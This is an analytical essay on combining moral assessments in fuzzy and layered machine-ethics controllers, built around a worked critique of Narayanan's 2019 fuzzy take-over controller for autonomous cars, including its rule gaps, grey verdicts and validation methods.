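# Combining Several Moral Assessments in Fuzzy and Layered Machine Ethics Controllers

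## Right and wrong, good and bad, and two ways to combine them

Machine ethics is the study of how to give a machine moral principles to apply when it chooses what to do. Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, distinguishes it from ethical design, in which engineers keep human values in view while they build a system, and from the ethics of autonomous systems, which asks whether people should build such systems at all. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes an early program from 2006 that advised nurses. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program gave the patient's autonomy less weight, because the patient might not foresee the consequences, and advised the nurse to try again.

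In some designs, separate evaluators score the same action from different moral points of view, and a combining controller turns the scores into a single decision. Ajit Narayanan's 2019 controller for a car that must decide when to take over from its driver combines one evaluator for right and wrong with another for good and bad. Designers have merged such judgements mainly by fuzzy logic, which works with degrees between 0 and 1, or by layers, in which one judgement filters, overrides or outranks another. It is an open question whether the merged decision still represents the ethical theories behind the scores, and whether it settles the conflicts between them.

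### Right and good

Philosophers sort moral concepts into two groups. Deontic concepts, such as obligatory, permissible, forbidden and, in everyday speech, right and wrong, concern what a person must, may or must not do. Evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, admirable, generous and courageous, concern worth. The deontic concepts are few and closely connected. An act is forbidden if it is not permissible, and obligatory if omitting it is forbidden.

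Tappolet argues in *The normativity of evaluative concepts* that only evaluative concepts come in degrees. One novel is better than another and one action more courageous than another, but nobody calls an action "more obligatory". Tappolet's explanation is that a person either performs an action or does not, so learning that it is a bit obligatory would not help them decide. One objection is that a person who has to choose between killing and lying ought to lie, which makes killing look more forbidden than lying. Tappolet replies that one prohibition takes priority over the other, and that priority is not a matter of degree. This reply is compatible with ranking duties, but a designer who gives an action a rightness of 0.6 has to explain how rightness can come in degrees.

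Duties and values also differ in how they conflict. Suppose twins are drowning, too far apart for a swimmer to reach both. The swimmer ought to save the first and ought to save the second. If two separate duties add up to a duty to do both, the swimmer ought to save both. If "ought" implies "can", the swimmer can save both, which is false. Two plausible principles and two plausible duties have produced a contradiction, so some philosophers deny that duties can conflict once a person has taken everything into account. Values do not lead to this contradiction, since a holiday by the sea and a holiday in the mountains can be equally desirable even though nobody can take both at once.

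Whether an action is right can differ from whether its effects are good. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which John wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work, but he is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. Sally gets to work sooner, so the effect is good, but a Kantian will call John's action wrong because he meant to deceive her. Suppose instead that John is honest and recommends the route he has good reason to think is shortest, but a burst pipe closes the road and Sally misses a meeting. The effect is bad, although John has done nothing wrong.

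### Three families of theory

Deontology judges choices by something other than their effects, usually by whether they conform to a duty or rule. In its most familiar forms, some choices are forbidden however good their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024) gives the example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs. A deontologist forbids the killing, whereas simple consequentialism requires it if nothing else is at stake.

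According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of the act or of something related to it, such as a general rule. Under utilitarianism, the classic version, people should produce the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that, on this view, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people. W. D. Ross, a deontologist, held that the duty to keep a promise does not depend on the good that keeping it does.

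Virtue ethics starts from character. A good action is one that a generous, honest or brave person would characteristically perform, and for the right reasons. Because a virtue is a settled disposition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) warns against inferring one from a single observed action. This makes virtue hard for an evaluator to score, since an evaluator is usually given only one proposed action.

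The three families often agree, as in Tolmeijer and colleagues' example of a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man while teenagers harass him. She spares him more pain than the teenagers lose in amusement, she follows a duty to help people in distress, and she shows courage and benevolence.

Machine ethics designs tend to pair deontology with "right and wrong" and consequentialism with "good and bad". The pairing is convenient but leaves out part of consequentialism, which also derives a view of what is right from what is good. On the classic version, the right act is the one that does more good than any alternative. An evaluator that reports only that braking would have fairly good effects has not shown that braking is right, because it has not compared braking with everything else the car could do. Actual effects can also differ from those an agent can foresee, and *Consequentialism*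 (2020), an encyclopedia entry, favors judging acts by the foreseeable ones. A controller needs a decision procedure, but the entry adds that consequentialism is primarily a standard of rightness and need not also serve as a procedure for everyday decisions.

Some designers draw the line between good and right differently. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, put moral rules such as "lying is evil" into a theory of the good, so their "good" includes much of what other designs treat as duty. Their theory of the right then reconciles those rules with what the agent wants and is able to do. For example, a starving orphan who steals an apple does something immoral by their theory of the good, but the theft may still be acceptable by a theory of the right.

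### Fuzzy inference, worked through with a restaurant tip

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, while a fuzzy set contains it to some degree from 0 to 1. The curve that gives the degree for each value is called a membership function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* separates a strict branch of mathematical logic from a looser engineering tradition, whose practitioners look for efficient methods and tolerate some imprecision. Fuzzy ethics controllers come from the engineering tradition.

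In fuzzy logic, a fixed function computes the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone. These degrees are therefore not probabilities, because the probability of "A and B" also depends on how A and B are related. When a coin is tossed, heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5, and the probability of both on one toss is 0. When two separate coins are tossed, the probability of heads is also 0.5 for each, but the probability that both land heads is 0.25.

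Most fuzzy controllers use a method now called Mamdani inference, which was first used to run a model steam engine. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999), Mamdani and Assilian converted a human operator's verbal rules of thumb into automatic control. They had set out to study how people might interact with a learning controller, but the verbal rules ran the engine far better than they had expected.

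Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making*, introduce fuzzy rules with a restaurant tip, and a slightly larger version of their example shows every step. A diner rates the food 7 out of 10 and the service 4. Let a rating x count as "high" to degree x/10 and as "low" to degree 1 − x/10. The food is then high to degree 0.7 and low to degree 0.3; the service is high to degree 0.4 and low to degree 0.6. The rule base has two rules:

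- If the food is high and the service is high, then the tip is high.
- If the food is low or the service is low, then the tip is low.

A rule's firing strength is the degree to which its "if" part holds. "And" takes the minimum, so the high-tip rule fires at min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4. "Or" takes the maximum, so the low-tip rule fires at max(0.3, 0.6) = 0.6.

Tips run from 0 to 20 percent. A tip of t percent counts as high to degree t/20 and as low to degree 1 − t/20, which gives one rising line and one falling line. Mamdani inference clips each line at the firing strength of its rule, so the rising line is capped at 0.4 and the falling line at 0.6. The controller then takes the higher of the two clipped lines at each point, which gives a single shape with three segments.

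| Tip (percent) | Height of the combined shape | Area | Area × its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| 8 to 12 | falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| 12 to 20 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 51.2 |
| Whole shape | | 10.0 | 90.1 |

The last step, defuzzification, turns the shape into one number. The usual choice is the centroid, the point at which the shape would balance if cut out of cardboard. Here the centroid is 90.1 / 10.0, a tip of about 9 percent.

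That 9 percent depends on several of the designer's decisions. The minimum is only one way to compute "and". Multiplying the degrees would have fired the high-tip rule at 0.28, and a third standard option, adding the degrees and subtracting 1, would have fired it at 0.1. The centroid also pulls results towards the middle. With these curves, a perfect meal earns 13.3 percent and a dreadful one 6.7 percent, and no pair of ratings gives a tip outside that range.

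Fuzzy merging also does not automatically let a strength make up for a weakness. Raising the food rating from 7 to 9 leaves the tip at 9 percent, because under these two rules only the worse rating counts. If one word is changed so that the second rule requires low food *and* low service, the original ratings give a tip of 10.6 percent, and the better food rating raises it to 11.7 percent. The controller is now compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. If the two inputs were scores for duty and for consequences, that one word would determine whether good consequences could offset a breach of duty.

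### Layered control

Robot builders have long divided control between levels. In a standard arrangement that Nallur describes, the top level generates goals ("deliver package"), the next turns goals into tasks ("pick up object"), and the lowest turns tasks into movements ("move arm up"). Other arrangements divide control by behaviour. In a subsumption architecture, which engineers have used for walking robots and small Mars rovers, each layer handles one behaviour. It links sensing directly to action, without an internal model of the surroundings.

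A higher level can steer a lower one without doing its work. It can set a goal and let the lower level choose how to reach it. It can filter plans, as a governor does, by letting the robot act on a plan only if it finds no broken rule. It can also override the lower level by interrupting its plan and substituting another. An ethical layer is a module of this kind that builders add to a robot's ordinary controller to check, score or change the actions the controller proposes.

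Adding a filter to the restaurant example shows how filtering differs from fuzzy merging. In this version, the lower level sets the tip from the food alone, and a higher level forbids any tip when the service scores below 5. A service score of 4 therefore means no tip, however good the food is. The drawback is an abrupt threshold, since service ratings of 4.9 and 5 lead to quite different results.

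Layered controllers also have weaknesses. Nallur points out that a rule-based governor copes badly with unanticipated situations because its designer has to choose the rules in advance, and that even simple contradictions between rules make its behaviour hard to guarantee. Narayanan adds that a machine cannot decide about something it has not sensed, a limit that applies equally to fuzzy controllers.

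### Hybrid designs as of 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted them by ethical theory. About half of the proposals relied on a single type of theory, most often deontology or consequentialism. None relied on virtue ethics alone. About a quarter were hybrids, which combine at least two types.

The survey divides hybrids by whether one theory dominates. In a hierarchical hybrid, one does. For example, a machine might follow its rules and maximise utility only when the rules conflict. Of the twelve hybrids classified, six put duty above consequences and one put consequences above duty. The other five had no fixed order, and only one of them, by Berreby and colleagues in 2017, combined just duties and consequences. A hierarchy of theories differs from a layered controller, since a programmer can write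 a strict ranking into a single module, and a separate ethical layer may apply only one theory.

Tolmeijer and colleagues thought each kind of hybrid left a problem unsolved. If the theories have no hierarchy, the designer has to specify how to combine their results and what happens when they conflict. A hierarchical design needs a rule for when the machine should switch from one theory to the other, and the backup theory may recommend something the leading theory rejects. The researchers could not determine which kind worked better. The same year, Nallur found no agreement on the best theory, technique or way to validate a design, and reported that builders mostly tested their machines on a few standard dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

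The survey largely leaves out fuzzy logic. Its list of technologies covers logic, probability, learning, optimisation and case-based reasoning but has no entry for fuzzy systems, and its 48 machines do not include Narayanan's 2019 controller. Fuzzy designs have continued to appear since, though not always to merge theories. Dyoub and Lisi use fuzzy rules to estimate the ethical risk in a situation and choose a response. They regard the main ethical theories as incompatible and think it is a mistake to build a machine out of pieces of each.

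## A fuzzy controller with one evaluator for right and one for good

In *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, Narayanan (2019) considers a car that can drive itself but has a human at the wheel. The human is driving at 50 mph on a multi-lane highway. Three sensors track the distance to the vehicle in front, the car's position in its lane, and its speed. An engineer would ask under what physical conditions the car should take over to prevent an accident. Narayanan adds the moral question of when the car may override the driver's autonomy in this way and when it should hand control back.

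The right/wrong evaluator and the good/bad evaluator receive the same three readings, and the combining controller uses only their two scores. Narayanan knew of no earlier use of fuzzy logic for ethical decisions in a machine. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) now gives a general definition of fuzzy ethical decision making as grading each action on several ethical dimensions, applying fuzzy rules, defuzzifying the scores and selecting an action. Narayanan's version is narrower because it scores only one action, taking over, and not alternatives such as sounding a warning.

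### Three readings and six rules

On all three inputs a higher reading means more risk. Distance and lane run from 1 to 10, and a high lane reading means that the car is near the edge of its lane. Speed runs up to 100 mph. The right/wrong evaluator has two rules:

- If distance, lane and speed are all low risk, then taking control is wrong.
- If distance, lane and speed are all high risk, then taking control is right.

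The good/bad evaluator has the same two conditions with different conclusions:

- If distance, lane and speed are all low risk, then taking control is bad.
- If distance, lane and speed are all high risk, then taking control is good.

The combining controller has the last two rules:

- If taking control is right and good, then the virtuous action is to take control.
- If taking control is wrong and bad, then the virtuous action is not to take control.

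Narayanan links right and wrong to the duty to take control in a given driving situation, and good and bad to the effect on the driver's autonomy. The evaluator for right and wrong is therefore meant to be broadly deontological, and the one for good and bad broadly consequentialist. Narayanan calls the controller that combines them a "virtuous meta-ethical controller", reasoning that a controller fulfils its function best when it takes both assessments into account.

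A supplementary table gives the membership functions:

| Where | Variable | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators, input | Distance | Low risk: 1 up to 5, 0 from 6 | High risk: 0 up to 5, 1 from 6 |
| Both evaluators, input | Lane | Low risk: 1 up to 8, 0 from 9 | High risk: 0 up to 7, 1 from 8 |
| Both evaluators, input | Speed | Low risk: 1 up to 40, 0 from 80 | High risk: 0 up to 40, 1 from 80 |
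| Right/wrong, output | Score, 1 to 10 | Wrong: 1 up to 7, 0 at 10 | Right: 0 up to 4, 1 from 7 |
| Good/bad, output | Score, 1 to 10 | Bad: 1 up to 4, 0 from 8 | Good: 0 up to 2, 1 from 6 |
| Combining controller, input | Right/wrong score | Do not take control: 1 at 1, 0 at 10 | Take control: 0 at 1, 1 at 10 |
| Combining controller, input | Good/bad score | Do not take control: 1 up to 5, 0 from 6 | Take control: 0 up to 5, 1 from 6 |
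| Combining controller, output | Verdict, 1 to 10 | Do not take control: 1 up to 5.5, 0 at 10 | Take control: 0 at 1, 1 from 5.5 |

The sensor curves and the curves for the combining controller's good/bad input are straight lines between these points, and the other curves are S-shaped. Narayanan chose all the values for demonstration and left designers free to replace them. Some of the curves overlap so heavily that a lane reading of 8, for instance, counts as both fully low risk and fully high risk.

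### A high-risk case from sensor to verdict

Suppose the readings are 8 for distance, 9 for lane and 85 mph for speed. Each reading is high risk to degree 1 and low risk to degree 0, so in both evaluators the high-risk rule fires at full strength and the low-risk rule does not fire.

The right/wrong evaluator is left with the whole "right" curve, which rises between 4 and 7 and stays at 1 until 10. *smf*, a manual page from MathWorks, the maker of the MATLAB software Narayanan used, gives the formula for the rising part. If u is the fraction of the way from 4 to 7, the height is 2u² in the first half and 1 − 2(1 − u)² in the second. The area under this slope is 1.5 and its balance point is 6.125. The flat part has an area of 3 and balances at 8.5. The centroid of the two together is (1.5 × 6.125 + 3 × 8.5) / 4.5 = 7.71.

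The "good" curve starts to rise earlier, at 2, and reaches 1 at 6. Its slope has an area of 2 and balances at 4.83, and its flat part has an area of 4 and balances at 8. The good/bad score is therefore (2 × 4.83 + 4 × 8) / 6 = 6.94.

The combining controller takes these two scores as inputs. The right/wrong score of 7.71 supports taking control to degree 0.87 and not taking control to degree 0.13. The good/bad score of 6.94 is above 6, so it supports taking control to degree 1 and not taking control to degree 0. The take-control rule fires at min(0.87, 1) = 0.87, and the other rule at min(0.13, 0) = 0. The controller then clips the output curve for "take control" at 0.87 and returns the centroid of the resulting shape, 6.47, as its verdict.

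The same steps for a car that is safe on every count give a much lower score from each evaluator but a fairly similar verdict:

| Readings | Right/wrong | Good/bad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fully low risk | 4.78 | 3.57 | 4.67 |
| All fully high risk | 7.71 | 6.94 | 6.47 |

The safest and the most dangerous situations are only 1.8 points apart on a scale from 1 to 10. As with the restaurant tip, the centroid pulls every result towards the middle.

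Intermediate degrees of risk have even less effect. If the high-risk car slows from 85 to 60 mph, its speed is high risk to degree 0.5 instead of 1, but the verdict only falls from 6.47 to 6.46. At 44 mph the degree is 0.1 and the verdict is 6.43. Clipping a curve lower makes the shape thinner but barely shifts its balance point, so when only one rule fires, its strength hardly affects the verdict. At 40 mph the high-risk rule stops firing and the verdict drops abruptly to 5.5, even though the method is designed for gradual change.

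### The simulation

Narayanan ran the controller in Simulink, MATLAB's simulation tool, for 10 units of time. The speed reading went through one full cycle, the lane reading through two and the distance reading through four, so that the three kinds of risk came together in different combinations. The output changed in steps, and Narayanan divided it into three classes:

| Class | Verdict | Samples | Share | Average verdict |
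|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: do not take over | Below 5 | 227 | 73.7% | 4.69 |
| 1: grey | 5 to 5.99 | 20 | 6.5% | 5.50 |
| 2: take over | 6 or more | 61 | 19.8% | 6.48 |

The averages for classes 0 and 2 are within 0.02 of the two verdicts computed above, as one would expect from a controller with almost no intermediate outputs.

The shares are percentages of samples, not of driving time, and Narayanan let the software vary the interval between samples. MathWorks' *Choose a Solver* explains that solvers of this kind take small steps when the model changes quickly and long ones when it changes slowly, so a long, uneventful stretch may yield few samples. The three input cycles were also artificial, with no data from real traffic, so the 19.8 percent does not estimate how often a car should take over.

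Narayanan then used two methods to test which evaluator had more influence on the verdict, and the results conflicted. Cluster analysis, which groups variables whose values are close together, put the verdict nearer to right/wrong (a distance of 104.47) than to good/bad (137.93). Linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best predicts the verdict, gave good/bad a weight of 0.67 and right/wrong only 0.22, and accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the verdict. Narayanan draws on the cluster result in the discussion and suggests that a stronger influence from duty may suit cars, while a robot that nurses elderly people might need curves that give more weight to autonomy.

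How close a score is to the verdict is a poor measure of its influence here. In the low-risk case above, the verdict of 4.67 is much closer to the right/wrong score (4.78) than to the good/bad score (3.57). In the high-risk case, the verdict of 6.47 is closer to the good/bad score (6.94) than to the right/wrong score (7.71). Most of the samples were low risk, which favours right/wrong. With equal numbers of fully low-risk and fully high-risk samples, good/bad would come out slightly closer, even with the same controller.

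The printed regression equation does not reproduce the controller's output. For the high-risk case, it gives a verdict of about 9.9 if speed is divided by ten, as it is on Narayanan's graph, and about 14.4 if it is not, while the controller gives 6.47. The most likely explanation is that the weights are standardised, so they apply to rescaled variables, while the constant belongs to the original scale. Even if so, regression cannot reliably separate the contributions of two scores that rise and fall together, as these must in this design.

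### Two evaluators with one source of information

Narayanan writes that the good/bad evaluator has different parameter values from the right/wrong evaluator. In the supplementary table, however, the two have identical curves for distance, lane and speed, apart from one figure of 10 that is evidently a misprint for 100. Their rules also have identical conditions, and only the output curves differ.

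For any set of readings, then, both low-risk rules fire at the same strength, and so do both high-risk rules. Readings that move one evaluator towards "right" also move the other towards "good", so the two scores express the same judgement of risk on different scales.

The good/bad evaluator is supposed to consider the driver's autonomy, but none of the three sensors collects information about the driver, such as whether the driver is awake, has chosen to overtake, or has refused help. The duty evaluator also has no information of its own, such as a traffic law or a promise to the passenger. Narayanan notes that the evaluators don't have to share variables, so a designer could give each its own inputs. The evaluators might then disagree, which never happened in the simulation, and the combining controller's two rules cover only agreement.

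### Mixed risks and the missing rules

Three readings that can each be low or high make eight combinations. Each evaluator has rules for only two of them, all low and all high. The fuzzy curves let a reading be partly low and partly high, so the two rules also apply slightly beyond those combinations, and the table shows exactly how far.

The low-risk rule fires, at least weakly, when distance is below 6, lane is below 9 and speed is below 80. If every reading on each scale is equally likely and the three are independent, the probability of this is 5/9 × 8/9 × 8/10, or 39.5 percent. The high-risk rule fires when distance is above 5, lane is above 7 and speed is above 40, which has a probability of 5/9 × 3/9 × 6/10, or 11.1 percent. Both rules fire in 1/9 × 2/9 × 4/10 of cases, or 1 percent. At least one rule fires in 39.5 + 11.1 − 1.0 = 49.6 percent of cases, and neither fires in 50.4 percent.

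Real readings are neither uniform nor independent, so the share on an actual road would differ. But the uncovered half includes situations where the decision matters a great deal. If a car is drifting over the edge of its lane at 95 mph on an empty road, perhaps because the driver has fallen asleep, lane and speed are fully high risk and distance is fully low risk, so no rule fires. No rule fires for a driver who is centred in the lane but tailgating at 95 mph, either.

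According to MathWorks' *evalfisOptions*, MATLAB sets the output to the mean of its range when no rules fire, and can display a warning. On a scale from 1 to 10, that mean is 5.5. The manual page describes a function that MathWorks introduced in 2018, and Narayanan used the 2015 version of MATLAB, but the results show the same behaviour. Both evaluators returned exactly 5.5 for all 20 grey samples.

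The combining controller handles this default like a real score, so missing rules in the first stage produce an exact tie in the second. A right/wrong score of 5.5 supports each option to degree 0.5, and so does a good/bad score of 5.5. Both of the controller's rules then fire at 0.5, which makes the combined shape level across the whole scale and puts its centroid at 5.5.

Narayanan interprets the grey class as a sign of mitigating circumstances, such as a low risk of collision or a low speed. Some grey cases fit this description, since one low reading stops the high-risk rule from firing. But the controller does not weigh the low reading against the high ones. The car drifting off an empty road at 95 mph gets the same 5.5 as a car travelling at 82 mph, centred in its lane and far from other traffic.

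The gap also affects when the car returns control to the driver. Narayanan suggests that it could do so when the verdict changes to class 0 from another class. Suppose the car has taken over because all three readings were high, and then slows to 40 mph while still close to the vehicle ahead and at the edge of its lane. The verdict is now grey, and Narayanan does not specify what the car should do. Narayanan's 2023 review proposes a level of automation at which a machine with a moral sense returns control to humans when it is morally undecided. If a grey verdict counts as indecision, the car would return control to the driver while the situation is still dangerous.

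Engineers who use fuzzy control know this problem. Khan's 2020 question on a MathWorks forum, *Getting Error/ warning for Fuzzy logic*, concerned a warning that no rules had fired and that the software had fallen back on the middle of the range. A 2024 reply advised making the rules cover the whole input space, so that at least one always fires. Dyoub and Lisi classify missing rules as a structural error that developers should find and remove before they use a fuzzy model for ethical decisions. Their example, a care robot whose patient refuses medicine, has two inputs with three levels each and rules that cover all nine combinations.

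### Rules learned from the controller's own output

Narayanan used the 308 samples as training data, aiming to have the machine derive more detailed moral rules than the six it started with. Each sample consisted of the three sensor readings, the two evaluators' scores and the class of the verdict.

The main learning method was NNge, a program by Brent Martin that classifies a new case by its similarity to known ones. It merges neighbouring examples of the same class into boxes, each with an upper and a lower limit on every variable. Martin explains in *NNge* that each box can be read as an if-then rule. In *Instance-based learning* (1995), he had found that merging examples this way made such classifiers more accurate and faster on standard test problems.

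NNge classified all 308 samples correctly. Narayanan reports three rules, with these limits:

| Class | Distance | Lane | Speed | Score labelled good/bad | Score labelled right/wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: do not take over | 0 to 6.0 | 0 to 8.25 | 0 to 79.9 | 4.75 to 5.46 | 3.54 to 4.47 |
| 1: grey | 0.48 to 9.86 | No limit | No limit | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2: take over | 5.0 to 10 | 8.04 to 10 | 66.1 to 85.4 | 7.03 to 7.73 | 6.04 to 6.97 |

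The labels on the two scores appear to be swapped. Based on the supplementary table, right/wrong reaches 7.71 at full risk and good/bad reaches 6.94. MATLAB estimates a centroid from sample points along the curve, and with 101 evenly spaced points the figures become 7.73 and 6.97. The last row gives exactly these upper limits, but lists 7.73 under good/bad and 6.97 under right/wrong. If the regression used the same labels, its weight of 0.67 belongs to right/wrong.

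Narayanan also used ten-fold cross-validation, a standard test in which a program learns from nine tenths of the samples, classifies the remaining tenth, and repeats this with a different tenth until it has classified every sample. NNge again scored 100 percent.

The task was harder for a small neural network. With three hidden units and 500 rounds of training, it classified every sample in classes 0 and 2 correctly but put all 20 grey samples in class 2. With four hidden units and 1,000 rounds, it classified all 308 samples correctly. In cross-validation, that network scored 95.13 percent and got only 5 of the 20 grey samples right. Training for 10,000 rounds raised the score to 98.43 percent. Narayanan suggests that the grey class was hard to learn because it had so few examples. It is also an odd target for a network that learns smooth functions, since every example in it has scores of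 exactly 5.5.

NNge's task was easy because it received both evaluators' scores, which are the only inputs the combining controller uses to compute its verdict. Two cut-offs on the higher of the two scores would have been enough to separate the classes, since that score is at most 5.46 in class 0, exactly 5.5 in class 1 and at least 7.03 in class 2. Cross-validation added little difficulty because all the samples came from one continuous run, so a held-out sample usually had close neighbours in the training data.

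The learned rules also match the controller less closely than their accuracy suggests. Narayanan takes the last rule to show that taking over is virtuous above 66 mph if the other two risks are high. But in the controller, the high-risk rule starts to fire at 40 mph, and a car at 50 mph with distance and lane readings of 10 gets a verdict of about 6.4, well inside class 2. The figure of 66.1 mph is only the lowest speed among the class 2 samples in this run.

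The upper speed limit, 85.4 mph, also comes from the run, and it suggests the shape of the input signals. A sine wave between 0 and 100 that starts in the middle is at 85.4 when a second wave, four times as fast and running from 0 to 10, first falls back to 5, the point at which distance stops being high risk. If all three inputs followed such waves, no rule fired for about 57 percent of the simulated time, which the 20 grey samples would represent.

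A score of 100 percent means that NNge recovered the classes that Narayanan's curves and cut-offs had produced. If the designer had reversed the rules, so that the car took over from safe drivers and left dangerous ones alone, a learning program could have recovered the reversed classes just as accurately. We would need to know independently which verdicts are correct before calling the learned rules morally correct. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that any benchmark for ethics assumes such a ground truth, and that even experts disagree about whether one exists.

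A less demanding test is possible without settling that dispute. Dyoub and Lisi distinguish verification, which looks for structural errors in a rule base, from validation, which compares the model with a reference that domain experts have helped to build. When they validated their care robot, they found that the model ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. They added this factor and a missing rule, but one of two test cases still failed. The model supported trying again later to degree 0.64, and the reference required more than 0.70. Experts can be wrong about ethics too, but such a comparison can at least produce evidence against the designer's model. Narayanan compared the learned rules only with the controller that had generated the data they were learned from.

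### Narayanan's case for the method

Narayanan mainly argues that strict rules are a poor basis for machine ethics. A car that avoids pedestrians only because it was hard-wired to has no way to handle a situation in which it must hit either ten children or one adult. Narayanan also thinks hard-wiring conflicts with the idea of an autonomous machine that makes informed decisions. It would be better to give the machine a few principles that everybody can accept and let it work out how they apply.

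Fuzzy logic suits this plan. Its rules are close to the ordinary language in which people conduct most moral arguments. It accepts continuous readings, whereas some earlier systems needed a yes or no for every morally relevant feature. Each verdict comes from explicit rules, which the machine can display as reasons, so people who reject a decision can still see how the car reached it, then adjust the curves or add variables. Narayanan regards this transparency as critical in dilemmas, and applies a version of this architecture to a car that must either hit a child or swerve towards an adult.

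The controller is transparent up to a point. Anyone can read the six rules and trace a verdict through them by hand, as in the worked case above, which nobody could do with a large neural network. But a reader cannot work out from the rules alone that a sleeping driver on an empty road gets 5.5. The reader also has to know the curves, notice which combinations the rules leave out, and look up how the software handles them.

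Narayanan also argues that the method reduces human bias, because programs that learn ethics from human examples can pick up the prejudices in them, whereas this controller generates its own training data. Narayanan's 2023 review describes later work that uses a simulation to generate a thousand sample cases, from which a car, a drone or another robot could learn moral rules. But Narayanan concedes in the 2019 paper that humans still supply the first principles and membership functions. This leaves most of the opportunity for bias in place, because the membership functions determine the verdict in every simulated case. If a designer sets the start of high-risk speed at 40 mph because of a prejudice about fast drivers, all the simulated cases will reproduce that prejudice.

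The safety argument has a similar limit. Narayanan opens with four deaths involving partly automated cars and suggests that a car with an ethical component might have avoided harm that a car blindly following instructions did not. In one of these crashes, in Florida in 2016, the car failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. An ethical evaluator using the same sensors would have received a distance reading that indicated no danger and would have rated taking action as wrong.

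The claim that the principles are uncontroversial is the most persuasive part of the case. Few people would object to a car that leaves a safe driver alone, or to one that takes over when the driver is too close, too fast and leaving the lane at the same time. People can agree on these rules because they cover only the two extremes. To cover the cases in between, a designer would have to decide whether the car should override someone who is driving much too fast but is otherwise in full control, and make a similar decision for each of the other five combinations. Those rules would be harder to agree on, and in those cases a driver's autonomy and a duty to prevent harm might require different answers.

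## What the fuzzy controller does when right and good disagree

Narayanan's two evaluators never disagreed in the take-over simulation, but they soon would if a designer gave each its own inputs. Suppose an alert driver deliberately pulls up close behind a lorry before overtaking it. An evaluator for duty might rate taking control as right because a collision is possible, while an evaluator with information about the driver's wishes rates it as bad. The combining controller has only two rules, one for "right and good" and one for "wrong and bad", and neither covers this case.

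### Three conflicts worked through the curves

If the right/wrong score is 8, the controller's S-shaped right/wrong curves support taking control to degree 1 − 2 × (2/9)² = 0.90 and not taking control to degree 0.10. If the good/bad score is 3, its good/bad curves support taking control to degree 0 and not taking control to degree 1, as they do for any score up to 5. With these two scores, the take-control rule fires at min(0.90, 0) = 0, and the rule against taking control fires at min(0.10, 1) = 0.10.

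The controller then clips the output curve for "do not take control" at 0.10. This leaves a strip from 1 to 9 and a tail from 9 to 10. The strip has an area of 0.790 and a balance point of 5, and the tail has an area of 0.033 and a balance point of 9.25. The verdict is (0.790 × 5 + 0.033 × 9.25) / 0.823 = 5.17.

If the scores are swapped, so that taking control is fairly wrong (3) but has good effects (8), each step is mirrored and the verdict is 5.83. If taking control is wholly wrong (1) and wholly good (10), both rules fire at 0 and the software defaults to the middle of the scale.

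| Right/wrong | Good/bad | Take-control rule | Do-not-take-control rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.10 | 0 | 5.83 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.50 |

All three verdicts fall in the grey class. The sharpest of the three conflicts gets a verdict of 5.5, the same as a situation for which the evaluators have no rules.

### A lean that comes from the slopes

The first two verdicts lean slightly towards the good/bad score, falling below the midpoint of 5.5 when the effects are bad and above it when they are good. This follows from the shapes of the two pairs of curves, not from a moral priority of effects over duty. The good/bad curves switch completely between 5 and 6, so a score of 3 or 8 shuts one of the rules off. The right/wrong curves change gradually over the whole scale, so the opposing rule still fires weakly at the same scores.

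The two verdicts differ because the two scores have differently shaped curves. If the right/wrong score had the steep curves and the good/bad score the gradual ones, the verdicts would swap, giving 5.83 for right 8 with good 3 and 5.17 for right 3 with good 8. If both scores had the same pair of curves, steep or gradual, both verdicts would be exactly 5.5. Narayanan gives no ethical reason for the difference.

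The lean matters more at the scores the evaluators can produce. The right/wrong evaluator's lowest possible score is 4.78, for taking over from a perfectly safe driver. With the highest possible good/bad score, 6.94, the verdict is 6.12, which counts as "take over". In the most dangerous situation, where the evaluators agree, the verdict is 6.47. Moving the right/wrong evaluator from its strongest approval to its strongest objection therefore lowers the verdict by only 0.35 and doesn't change the decision.

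This controller lacks the veto a deontologist would expect, where a firm "wrong" rules out taking over however good the effects are. A good/bad score of 5 or below comes closer to a veto, because it stops the take-control rule from firing. Even then, the controller returns a grey verdict instead of a refusal if the right/wrong score exceeds about 6.95. Narayanan suggests that giving duty a stronger influence may suit cars, but these curves favour effects when the evaluators conflict.

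### Writing the missing rules

A designer could fill the gap by putting duty first:

- If taking control is right and bad, then take control.
- If taking control is wrong and good, then do not take control.

Or the designer could put effects first:

- If taking control is right and bad, then do not take control.
- If taking control is wrong and good, then take control.

With either pair added to the two published rules, and all the curves left alone, the three conflicts come out as follows:

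| Right/wrong | Good/bad | Published rules | Duty first | Effects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5.17 | 6.44 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.83 | 4.56 | 6.49 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.50 | 4.44 | 6.56 |

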